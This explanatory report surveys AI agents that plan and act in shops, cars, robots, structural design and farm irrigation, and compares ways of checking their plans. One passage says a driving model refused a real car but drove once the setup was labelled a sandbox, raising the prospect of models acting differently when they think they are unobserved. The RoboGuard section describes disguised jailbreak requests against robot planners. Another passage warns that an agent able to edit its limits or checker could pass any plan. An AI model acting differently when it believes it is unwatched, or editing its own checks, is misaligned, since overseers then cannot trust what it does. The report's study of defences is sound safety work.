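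Andon Labs has since opened shops to the public. At Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, an agent called Luna controls stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and hiring, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Luna spent about $13,000 within the first month. In September 2026, Slashdot and Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, both reported that the shop was losing money, though Schäfer adds that its employees were content. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna lost track of a policy it had written itself, and dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after being reminded of that policy.

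Early reports about these shops can be misleading. In May 2026, two weeks after an agent called Mona took over a café in Stockholm, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

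Bad perception and control explain little of this, because the agents mostly read messages, placed orders and set prices. The losses on tungsten cubes came from the agent's own decisions. Weak sales are harder to attribute, because a poor location or fading novelty could hurt a café's sales under any manager, and nobody ran a matching shop with a human in charge. Andon Labs also has an interest in the results, since its mission, according to IntuitionLabs, is to prepare for a future in which AI agents run whole businesses without people. Profits and comic failures both bring it attention, so the incidents that become public may not be typical.

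### Four models drive a Toyota Corolla

Driving tests provide better evidence of what went wrong, because a computer can record the model's visual input, its commands and the wheels' movements. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four general-purpose models drive a 2022 Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in an empty car park. The models probably had no special training for driving.

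A model could get camera pictures, stop the car, or send a command that set the steering, speed and duration. The car kept following its current command while the model was processing, and braked when the command ran out. A person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation, and after each failure the operator asked it to reflect on what went wrong. The table shows how far along the course each attempt got, and how long the model typically took to send a driving command after its previous action.

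| Model | Attempt 1 (%) | Attempt 2 (%) | Attempt 3 (%) | Median delay before a command (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 100 | not needed | 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 10 | 45 | 22.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.4 |

GPT-6 Astra's successful attempt took 5 minutes and 22 seconds, and Ramabadran and colleagues put its cost at $7.74. They expect a person would need well under a minute, though they report no human run. Eight of the 11 attempts ended before the car passed the first bend. None ended in a collision, because the safety driver braked whenever the car left the course or was about to hit something.

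Perception errors contributed to all eight of those early failures. The models could see both rows of cones but misjudged which side of the first diagonal row the lane was on. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly assumed that the cones' colours marked the left and right edges of the lane, so it applied a sound plan, keeping to the middle, to the wrong lane.

The two failed attempts that got furthest went wrong in the planning. On its first run, Astra straightened the wheel and commanded a speed of 1.5 metres per second shortly before a right turn. It was sending a command about every ten seconds, in which time the car would travel 15 metres at that speed. The car's turning radius at the steering angle it typically reached was about 16 metres. By the time Astra commanded full right steering, the car had too little room left to turn. On its second run, Astra never commanded more than 0.8 metres per second,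 and it checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13.

Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same turn on its third attempt and commanded 30% steering. That setting gives the car a turning radius of about 39 metres, but the next stretch of the course ran only 27 metres across the car park, so a quarter turn would not have fitted. Fable had made 30% its default after its second attempt, when full steering turned the car more sharply than it expected. The instructions may have contributed to that expectation, because the version given to every model listed about 60 seconds for a 90° turn at full steering and one metre per second. In the trials, the turning radius at full steering was 16 metres, so the turn would have covered about 25 metres and taken about 25 seconds.

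Other failures came partly from the car itself. When a model asked for full steering, which meant turning the wheel 180°, the wheel typically reached only 129°. The wheel also did not turn until the car was rolling, so a steering change took about four seconds from a standstill and two when the car was moving. Fable often let its commands expire and left the car stationary while it worked out the next one, which made its turns slower to start. On its third attempt, Sol requested a speed of one metre per second, but the car was travelling at 2.8 metres per second when it crossed the cones. No model could have known about these behaviours in advance, but a careful driver would have left more room after the first attempt.

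An action's precondition can also hold in the picture the model receives but no longer hold when the car carries out the action. Grok 4.6 sent the last command of its second attempt 17 seconds after it last received a picture, and the car had rolled 7.4 metres in the meantime. The planning puzzles and the simulated kitchen could not reveal this error, because nothing in them moves while the model generates its response.

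Delay also makes rejecting a plan more disruptive. In an early version of the system, models drew a path for the car to follow, and a program rejected any path that was too tight. The models then guessed new numbers, which took another round of planning while the car rolled on or stood waiting. In one test, the program rejected a valid turn because the car had moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning it. The models also estimated distances in metres poorly from a picture. The final version therefore uses percentages of full steering, carries out the nearest command the car can manage, and rejects only excessive speeds.

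Models did not always correct the mistakes they found. After its second attempt, Grok planned to send each new command before the last one ran out, but on its third attempt it let every command expire. Sol planned to ignore the colours of the cones, then drove straight on and failed at the same point as before. Similarly, models in the household simulators could recognise a hazard and still write a plan that contained it.

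Walford (2026), in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo*, describes the researchers as three tech workers who met at an AI mathematics start-up. They had no support from the makers of the car or the models, so they had less reason than most to favour one result. But each model had only one independent trial, because its attempts shared a conversation. The scores also depend on how far the car was allowed to stray from the centre line. The researchers counted progress only within four metres of it, and with a three-metre limit Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%.

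The trial also cannot rule out that a model might drive less carefully if it believes it is in a sandbox. During development, Astra often refused to control a real car, and assurances about the safety driver only made it refuse sooner. It drove reliably after the researchers cut most references to a physical vehicle and gave the control program a name containing the word "sandbox".

### Robots in a home and a factory

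In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs also put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner that had to help deliver butter to someone in another room. The best model scored 40%, and people given the same tasks averaged 95%.

In one run, the robot was low on battery and failed to dock with its charger. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was right to plan a recharge, but it had no useful backup plan when docking failed. It wrote pages of theatrical text about its predicament, when a short request for human help would have been more likely to save the battery. A validator would have approved the plan to recharge, since a formal model of the robot would normally assume that docking works.

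Robots do much better at a narrow job in a place arranged for it. Industrial robots, for example, have welded and painted car bodies for decades. The designers of a production line decide in advance most of what the household robot had to work out, such as which objects will turn up and where they should go. A high success rate in a factory is therefore weak evidence of how well the robot itself plans, unless it is clear how much people prepared beforehand. Even a robot that succeeded 96% of the time would fail about 40 times in every thousand tries, so the factory would still need a way to catch and correct failures.

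### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

A research proposal is a plan whose main limits are time, money and access to people. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 experts carry out ideas for research on language models, mostly new ways of prompting them. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24.

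The researchers assigned the ideas at random within each expert's preferred topics and did not reveal where any idea came from. The experts could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Four or five reviewers, who also did not know the source of the idea, then scored the project. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the same ideas as written proposals. The table shows the average scores out of ten.

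| Measure | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, on paper | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at the start and lower on every measure at the end. There is strong evidence that their scores fell more than those of the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance. The experts also spent less time on the model's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas. This probably explains little of the drop, since reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

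Few of the ideas were impossible to carry out. Both the people and the model had to propose ideas that a researcher could finish in three months. Of the 66 experts who signed up, 23 did not finish, but only one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out.

The model was worse at judging what could be done in three months. Six of its ideas called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to rate large numbers of answers. The experts replaced these ratings with automatic ones to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. If the source of an idea made no difference, all six cases would be the model's ideas only about 2% of the time.

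A step that exceeds a project's resources can make the proposal look better. One of the six ideas concerned prompts that adapt answers to different cultures. A reviewer who read the proposal thought its planned analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution. The expert who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved.

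But the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more when Si and colleagues left out all six. Most of the drop seems to have come from methods that worked less well than reviewers had expected. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would succeed and almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons and high computing requirements. On most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterward.

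The reviewers in both rounds were experts, so the study is a warning about human checkers as well as language models. The warning applies best to plans whose success nobody can calculate beforehand, such as a new prompting method, where a reviewer has to guess whether it will help. It applies less well to the design of a beam, because an engineer can calculate the stress in it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of ideas that models produce with the range in published papers, but does not test whether the models' ideas would work.

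## Experiments comparing ways of checking a plan

A language model that checks its own plan by rereading it has only the text to go by, much like the reviewers who overrated untried research ideas from written proposals alone. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed an arrangement called LLM-Modulo, in which models suggest plans but never decide whether a plan is acceptable.

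### The model proposes and a checker decides

The arrangement is a loop:

1. The model reads the request and writes a candidate plan.
2. If a checker needs the plan in a formal notation, the model translates it.
3. Several checkers examine the plan, each for a different aspect.
4. If any checker objects, the objections go back to the model as a new prompt, and it writes another plan.
5. The loop ends when every checker accepts.

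Any plan the loop outputs satisfies everything the checkers test, however weak the model is. But the loop finds a plan only if the model eventually suggests a good one. The model can also help experts write the formal rules the checkers use, provided that people correct those rules. Someone still has to supply each checker, which Kambhampati and colleagues concede can take substantial work.

People can also check plans, but Kambhampati warns against having a person prompt a model repeatedly until the plan is right, in slides for a 2024 tutorial at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The person may be supplying the answer, like the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to their body language.

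The 2024 paper's main evidence was that, on average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans for competition-style puzzles ran without errors and reached the goal, and that GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. In one test, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended up with a wrong one.

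The claim that models cannot plan has not survived, as the competition results of Corrêa and colleagues show. The case for an external checker doesn't depend on that claim. Suppose a share *g* of a model's plans are good, and a checker accepts all of these but also a share *f* of the bad ones. The share of accepted plans that are good is then

g / (g + (1 − g)f)

If the checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad plans, only 58% of accepted plans are good for a model with GPT-4's 12% success rate, compared with 99% for a model whose plans are good 90% of the time. Such a checker therefore looks reliable when the planner is strong or the tasks are easy, but the share of bad plans among those it accepts rises without warning as the tasks become harder. If the checker accepts no bad plans, every accepted plan is good in both cases.

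Error messages may help little once a model has been trained on examples. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had small models describe planning problems for a conventional planner. For one model, training on examples raised the share of well-formed descriptions that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%. Adding up to five rounds of error messages raised it only to 80.7%.

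Such messages can also mislead a model. In one example, a description omits the road between two places, so no truck can move. The right repair is to restore that road, but a model told only that the problem has no solution could add a road that doesn't exist, and the planner would then find a plan.

### A simulator that decides whether a building passes

*Vibe Building* (October 2026) tested the same division of labour on structural design. Its benchmark, VB-Bench, contains 3,577 buildings covered by design codes from China, Europe, the United States, India, Japan and New Zealand. A brief describes the building in words, a sketch or photographs, and the designer has to choose the column thickness, beam proportions, concrete grade and layout of stiffening walls and cores.

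A simulator calculates how the structure responds to gravity and to the wind and earthquake loads in the building code. It returns a margin for each limit, and a design passes only if no margin is negative.

The researchers' own system, PE-Loop (Physics-Engine-in-the-Loop), first tests a design with the thickest column available, 2.5 m. If the design fails, thinner columns will probably fail too, so the system sends the language model the limits that the design broke. The model then picks one change, such as adding a wall or a core. If the design passes, a program repeatedly halves the range of sizes to find the thinnest column that passes. With 45 possible sizes, this takes at most six more simulator runs, plus one to confirm the result.

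The model can make up to three changes within 15 runs. If no design passes, the system reports that it found none, though one may still exist. This happened in 8% to 12% of its answers, depending on the model.

On 59 simpler buildings, a search program without a language model found feasible designs as often as PE-Loop, which uses one. Its main advantage was that it used 56% of the simulator budget on average, while the search used almost all of it. PE-Loop's designs also held up better in later wind tests, perhaps partly because they contained 5.7% more concrete.

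The researchers compared PE-Loop with four general-purpose agent harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, on 130 buildings that needed a layout change. These agents could call the same simulator up to 15 times, but decided for themselves when to submit. PE-Loop's designs met the simulated limits in 77% to 91% of cases, depending on which of four language models it used. Codex's designs met them in 14% to 83% of cases with the same models.

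*Vibe Building* attributes PE-Loop's steadiness to the fact that only the simulator can accept a design. But PE-Loop also leaves most of the search to a fixed program, so the language model would have less influence whichever checker was used. Slow responses also hurt some of the other agents. Openclaw, for example, reached the 30-minute limit in 93% of its answers when it used Kimi K3.

### Replacing the simulator with a judge model

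A second experiment changed only the checker. The researchers ran PE-Loop three times on each of 60 buildings, with either the simulator or a judge model deciding which designs passed. The judge saw the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, but no simulator output. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the changes in every run. The simulator then tested all the final designs.

| Checker in the loop | Designs accepted, of 180 | Accepted designs that met the limits | False acceptances | Time per design (s) |
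|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 140 (77.8%) | 140 (77.8%) | 0% | 111 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89 (49.4%) | 37 (20.6%) | 58.4% | 238 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72 (40.0%) | 31 (17.2%) | 56.9% | 343 |

More than half of the designs each judge accepted broke a limit. The stronger judge accepted fewer designs, but almost the same share of them broke a limit. None of the designs accepted by the simulator did, but this was guaranteed because the final verdict came from the same simulator.

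The judges accepted bad designs and also sent the search in the wrong direction, so about 45% of the evaluations went to misdirected repairs. Searching for the thinnest acceptable column probably also raised the rate of false acceptances. The search keeps removing material as long as the judge accepts the design, so it tends to end on a design that the judge wrongly accepts. A judge might do better on designs that had not been adjusted to pass its review.

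This experiment tests access to evidence as well as judgement. An experienced engineer could not reliably tell from a list of dimensions whether a storey will sway by 6 mm or 7.5 mm, and would run the calculation. Comparison with the other agents suggests that access matters a great deal. The four harnesses running DeepSeek-V4-Flash could consult the simulator, and 74% to 84% of their designs met the limits, even though the agents decided when to submit. Those figures come from a larger and easier set of buildings, but the gap from 20.6% is wide. The researchers did not test a judge that could see the margins, so it is unknown how often one would approve a failing design.

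Judge models may do better when the fault is visible in the text, such as a plan that never opens the fridge, than when finding it takes a calculation, such as how far a tower will sway. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) reports that a judge reviewing household plans in plain language caught most of the errors. That result does not show how many good steps the judge wrongly flagged.

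### Accepted designs that failed later checks

In the main comparison, the researchers also ran each finished design through three checks that the loop had never used. The first applied a recorded earthquake, scaled to suit the site, the second applied three ten-minute records of gusting wind, and the third tested whether the beams met a rule about their proportions. The table shows the share of PE-Loop's 390 answers that passed the simulator's original checks, and the share that also passed each later check.

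| Language model | Original checks (%) | Earthquake (%) | Wind (%) | Beam rule (%) | All checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 46.4 | 35.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.4 | 58.2 | 68.7 | 34.9 | 23.6 |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.9 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 |

With its best model, PE-Loop passed the original checks nine times out of ten but passed all the checks only about a third of the time. The other agents' pass rates also fell when all the checks were counted. With GLM 5.2 Fast, Claude Code led PE-Loop by ten points on the original checks and by less than three on the full set.

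The earthquake results somewhat overstate the number of code violations because the researchers applied this analysis to every design, while the Chinese code requires it only for taller buildings. In other respects the later checks are lenient. They simulate shaking in only one direction and assume that the structure always springs back undamaged. They also use the same physical model as the loop, so they could not reveal a mistake in that model.

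The beam rule shows how an omitted constraint can undermine a search. The clear span of a beam between two columns must be at least four times the beam's depth. In PE-Loop's standard frame, the beam's depth is 0.8 times the column's thickness, so thicker columns make the beam deeper and its clear span shorter. With column centres 6 m apart and columns 1.40 m thick, the beam is 1.12 m deep and spans 4.60 m, a ratio of 4.1. With columns 1.45 m thick, the ratio is 3.9 and the design breaks the rule.

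On the 59 simpler buildings, 43% to 72% of the designs rated feasible in simulation broke this rule. PE-Loop had the highest rate because it thickens the columns before it considers a new layout. A builder could physically cast such a beam, but the code prohibits it, so the designer would have to change it. *Vibe Building* overstates the problem by calling these designs unbuildable.

Shallower beams would have fixed 123 of PE-Loop's 126 violations. When the researchers built the rule into the loop, the share of designs for the 130 harder buildings that passed the original checks fell from 91.3% to 61.5%, but the share that passed every check rose from 35.6% to 45.4%. Average concrete use fell by a tenth. The lower pass rate on the original checks reflected a better checker, because many of the earlier passes had relied on columns that the rule forbids.

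### Estimating what a robot can do

A robot's plan needs a check on geometry as well as on the order of actions. Robohub's *Integrated Task and Motion Planning (TAMP) in Robotics* describes a robot that has to put a banana on either of two desks. A purely symbolic planner may choose the first desk even though other objects there leave no room, producing a symbolically valid plan that the robot can't carry out.

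SayCan, a system that Google researchers described in 2022, used learned estimates to avoid choosing actions the robot was unlikely to complete. It multiplied the language model's probability that a skill was a useful next step by the robot's estimated chance of carrying it out. Suppose the model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "go to the sink" 0.3, but the sponge is out of reach and the estimated chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the sink. Text2Motion, published in 2023, applied the idea to whole sequences of skills, because the way a robot puts down one object can determine whether it can reach another.

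This kind of estimate steers the robot away from unlikely actions but doesn't forbid impossible ones. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Meta-Ctrl* and list a published result in which SayCan completed 1% of a set of household tasks. The listed systems used different language models and simulators, so the 1% figure is a poor measure of SayCan's method.

### Robot programs tested in simulation

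Newer agents can write a robot's program and test it before anyone uses it. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three such agents in 28 simulated environments. The tasks included packing parts onto a rack, pressing a high button with a stick and sweeping cubes into a drawer. An agent could reset the simulator, try actions and observe the results, spending up to $20 on model use per program. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on 100 new versions of the task without a language model.

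In the 16 environments that had a hand-built planner, the planners succeeded 47% of the time. Programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 56% of the time, those by Claude Opus 5 82% and those by GPT-6 Astra 95%. In environments where the number of objects varied, the programs by Claude and Astra needed about two seconds and half a second of computing per task, respectively, compared with 29 seconds for the planners.

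The agents used the simulator to accept or reject programs and also to correct their understanding of the robot. In one run, Claude wrote a geometric model of a robot arm from memory. The simulator did not report the hand's position, so Claude had the arm hold a cube and move it around, and used the cube's reported position to track the hand. This cut the geometric model's typical error from 38.9 mm to 1.8 mm. In another run, Claude searched for awkward starting positions, such as a stick lying against a wall, and added them to its tests.

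Letting a model design its own tests seems to help. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 84% of the time across all 28 environments when it had the simulator's source code and could run its own tests. With the same code and budget, it succeeded 28% of the time when a fixed program ran the tests and returned only standard error messages. That version also had extended reasoning switched off, so testing may not explain the whole difference. An abstract of *CaP-X*, another framework for robot-programming agents, also reports that agents were more robust when they had feedback from execution, combined with repeated attempts and other aids.

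Testing did not prevent the agents from misunderstanding the task. In the main experiment, they had to infer parts of the goal from rewards and pictures. In a sorting task, GPT-6 Astra's programs assigned cubes to bins by their order in the data. This worked with four cubes and failed every time with twenty. When the agent could read the correct bin for each cube in the source code, its average success rose from 43% to 95%. One of Claude's programs for a shelving task scored zero because the agent never discovered which shelf was correct.

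These results come from simulated robots that know the exact position of every object. The final tests also used the same simulator the agents had used to develop their programs, so an error in its physics would not have lowered any score.

### Ruling out bad actions while the plan is being written

Meta-Ctrl, which Yidou-Weng and colleagues presented in August 2026, prevents violations instead of finding them afterwards. A language model writes a plan one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. Meta-Ctrl changes those probabilities:

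weight of a token = P(model writes it) × P(the plan can still satisfy every rule)

The second factor comes from a program that tracks facts such as which doors are open and what the robot is holding. This factor resembles SayCan's estimate of success, except that it is exactly zero if no valid plan could follow. If the dishwasher is shut, the model cannot write "put the mug in the dishwasher" until it has written a step to open it.

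The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, in two household simulators. It gives the percentage of plans that ran to the end and the percentage that achieved the goal.

| Method | VirtualHome, ran | VirtualHome, goal reached | BEHAVIOR, ran | BEHAVIOR, goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 23.6 | 21.3 | 16 | 10 |
| Model with only the format enforced | 97.3 | 1.4 | 20 | 12 |
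| Classical planner with the full formal model | 84.6 | 47.2 | 37 | 13 |
| Search using Meta-Ctrl's rules, no language model | 93.1 | 83.8 | 77 | 31 |
| Model with Meta-Ctrl | 97.7 | 90.4 | 89 | 34 |

The classical planner had the benchmark's own description of every action, which contained more information than Meta-Ctrl's rules. It found a plan for nearly every problem, but most of those plans failed to reach the goal in the simulator. Yidou-Weng and colleagues call them "confidently wrong plans" and attribute the failures to mismatches between the simulated home and either the formal model or the language for stating goals. A validator using the same formal model would have approved these plans.

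By contrast, enforcing only the format produced VirtualHome plans that nearly always ran but almost never achieved anything, like the empty satellite schedules that stayed within every limit. In a related test, the model was asked to turn on a light and wrote only that the person was next to the light, which was already true.

Most of Meta-Ctrl's success in VirtualHome comes from the rules, since a search without a language model reached 83.8%. The prompts there include 82% of the preconditions the plans depend on. In BEHAVIOR they include only 24%, and Meta-Ctrl had to take others from a public catalogue of objects. It made 89% of the plans run, but only 34% reached the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no such help, reached the goal in 84%. A planner therefore still needs to know what the task requires, even when each action is guaranteed to be possible.

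The rules can also be too strict. They rejected 17 of the 100 reference plans for BEHAVIOR, partly because some of those plans "open" a bucket, while Meta-Ctrl's rules treat buckets as having no lid. The method also can't handle open-ended arithmetic on continuous quantities, so it is better suited to checking whether a dishwasher is closed than to tracking a van's battery charge.

On a real robot arm, all 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans for three tasks were valid and 51 succeeded. The other nine failed because of errors in perception or grasping. Llama on its own wrote three valid plans in 60 attempts. Meta-Ctrl guarantees that a plan is valid for the world as the robot perceives it, so a valid plan can still fail if the camera misses an object.

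A formal checker may also reach no verdict, as happened when *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate plans for a program that tests them against logical rules. Counting these "unknown" results as "valid" would make the checker look more reliable than it is. Formal methods can be slow too. In *SokoBench* (2026), having a model write the problem in PDDL and call a planner took considerably longer than having it work out the answer alone.

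| Checker | Catches | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model that only reads the plan | Missing steps and other faults visible in the text | Limits that require calculation | Little to set up, but two to three times as long per design as the simulator in the building test |
| Validator with a formal model | Every broken rule in the model | Conditions the model omits or gets wrong | Experts' time to write and correct the model |
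| Simulator that returns margins | Designs that exceed a simulated limit, and by how much | Loads and code rules outside its checks, and errors in its physics | Building the simulator, then up to 15 runs per design in PE-Loop |
| Separate tests after acceptance | Designs that pass only under the conditions used in the search | Errors in any physical model that both stages share | For recorded earthquakes, 10 to 100 times the computing of the basic analysis |
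| Learned estimates of a robot's abilities | Actions the robot is unlikely to manage | Impossible actions that receive a high estimate | Training data for the robot's skills |
| Agent's own tests in a simulator | Program failures in the situations it tries | Misunderstood goals and untried situations | A simulator and up to $20 of model use per program |
| Rules enforced during writing | Every action that breaks an encoded rule | Missing rules, perception errors and open-ended arithmetic | Rules for each family of tasks and access to the model's token probabilities |

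## Building feasibility checks into the oversight of agents

An organisation that lets agents run machines, order goods or move robots has to decide when to run each kind of checker, who maintains it and what happens after a rejection. Researchers have tested parts of such an arrangement, mostly with rules about customer service or harm to people. No published test seems to cover a complete arrangement for energy, materials, time and strength, so some of the steps below are only proposals.

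### Listing the limits and deciding who owns them

Suppose a farm uses an agent to plan each night's irrigation. The farm first needs a list of limits that records where each one comes from and who may change it.

| Limit | Value | Source | Kind | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water for irrigation | 450 m³ (500 m³ stored, less 50 m³ for fighting fires) | Level sensor and fire plan | hard | Farm manager |
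| Pump flow | 60 m³ per hour | Manufacturer's data sheet | hard | Maintenance engineer |
| Water drawn per day | 600 m³ | Licence | hard | Licensing authority |
| Finish by 6 a.m. | | Cheaper electricity at night | soft | Farm manager |

A limit's owner should be someone who can find out its true value and who is accountable if the listed value is wrong. The agent has to read the list but should not be able to change it. An agent that could edit the fire reserve could make almost any plan pass, and it might do so without bad intentions if it mistook the reserve for an outdated figure.

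The agent also shouldn't control the checker's program or measurements. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own checker for satellite schedules, the checker contained the same mistake as the schedules and approved them. A safer design runs the checker under a separate account, connects it directly to the water meter and logs who changed each limit and why. Argument and incidents like the satellite one support this separation, but nobody seems to have compared locked and editable checkers in an experiment.

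*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a similar separation for people, so that nobody who benefits from an agent's output also approves it. On the farm, a contractor paid per field should not approve the watering plan.

### Checking the whole plan before the first action

The agent then has to submit its plan in a form that a program can read, such as a list of fields with a start time and a volume for each. If it proposes 70 m³ for each of six fields, the program calculates that the total is 420 m³, which is 6.7% below the 450 m³ available, and that pumping will take seven hours. These checks take very little computation, so they can run before any simulation and before a person spends time on the plan.

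*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested this order of work on software agents that handled airline bookings, shop orders and computer files. The agent writes its plan as a chart of steps and branches. Before the agent acts, a verification program checks that every step's precondition will hold, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible path through it obeys the organisation's rules. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked no more than 24 hours ago. The verifier rejects this plan because the airline also requires a check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip.

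A second program checks each action again just before the agent carries it out, since the agent may depart from its plan. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its written description, the program stops the run, because the verification relied on that description. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, counting only tasks that it completed without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Completed, no checks (%) | Completed, with Soteria (%) | Cost per task, no checks | Cost per task, with Soteria |
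|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.0 | 88.0 | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Shop | 46.5 | 90.4 | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 11.6 | 18.6 | $0.97 | $0.43 |

With checks, none of the four models tested broke a rule in any of the 207 tasks, but the design guaranteed this because the same rules blocked bad actions and counted violations. The higher completion rates are better evidence that the checks help. Claude completed more airline tasks with checks than the 64% it finished without them, even when tasks with violations count as completed. On file and document tasks, it completed less than the 30% it finished without checks by the same count, so the checks made it safer but less productive there.

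Checking the plan before the start did not remove the need to check each step. With GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, verifying only the plan cut violations from 13 to 10, while the full system used by He and colleagues eliminated them. All the rules concerned company policy and the order of actions. A pumping plan would also need rules based on running totals.

### Watching the plan as it runs

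A plan that passes a feasibility check at ten in the evening can become infeasible by midnight. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their robotics survey, *Physical AI*, that the preconditions of a valid plan may stop holding while a robot is carrying it out. The farm can guard against this by comparing the forecast with the meter reading after each field.

Suppose the meter shows 154 m³ after two fields instead of the expected 140, perhaps because of a leak. At that rate, all six fields will need 462 m³, and the margin has fallen from 6.7% to −2.7%. The 296 m³ still available can supply the other four fields with 74 m³ each, slightly less than the 77 m³ they would have drawn. If nobody checks until five fields are done, the whole shortage falls on the last one, which gets 65 m³. Comparing the meter with the plan early prevents the plan from breaking the limit and leaves more ways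 to repair it.

This comparison is a proposal, although it uses ordinary engineering practice. It covers only what the farm measures. In the simulated kitchens, feedback after each step nearly eliminated impossible actions but did not detect contaminated food. Similarly, a water meter would not show that a pipe was watering the wrong field.

An agent should pause before a step that can't be undone, even when the evening's forecast looks good, and the checker should take fresh measurements. If the plan adds fertiliser to the reservoir, for example, nobody can take it out again, and the water may no longer be fit for livestock. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms already let agents pause before consequential actions and resume only after a recorded decision. Amazon's version lets a person either simply approve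 the action or change its details first. This shows that the mechanism is available, but not that the people using it catch infeasible plans.

After the last step, someone should compare the final state with the goal, then record the forecast use, the measured use and the cause of any difference. If the farm draws 10% more than planned every night, its owner should correct the consumption figure. Soteria does part of this for software. It can require an agent to read a file back after writing it, and it checks at the end for duties still outstanding. Whether such reviews make later physical plans more feasible is untested.

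### Turning general rules into limits for one scene

A fixed list of forbidden places suits a farm because its fields don't move, but a mobile robot encounters new rooms and people, so its designers cannot list every forbidden place in advance. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built RoboGuard, a system for this situation.

The designers first write general rules, such as "do not harm anyone". While the robot works, it keeps a map of the regions and objects it has detected. A language model takes the rules and the map and writes constraints for that scene in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. If a person is standing in the region ground_21, the model can write G(!goto(ground_21)), which means the robot must never go there. This model does not receive the user's request, so a user cannot prompt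 it to drop a rule.

A conventional program then compares the robot's plan with the constraints. The paper describes the result as following the original plan as far as safety allows. In the published algorithm, the program leaves the plan unchanged if it satisfies the constraints, and otherwise returns the safety constraints instead. The robot therefore stays safe but may not finish the job.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with 70 harmful requests, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person, in three simulated settings. Without RoboGuard, a robot planner running on GPT-4o refused almost all the plainly worded requests. When an attack program disguised the requests, 92.3% succeeded without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's map and constraints succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful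 requests and blocked none of the safe tasks.

The guarantee covers only the constraints that the language model writes. Most failures came from missing constraints, for example when the model did not recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. Removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of tests. The guarantee depends just as much on the map. In one trial, the robot explored freely until it found a person, and RoboGuard then barred it from approaching. If the camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no constraint to enforce.

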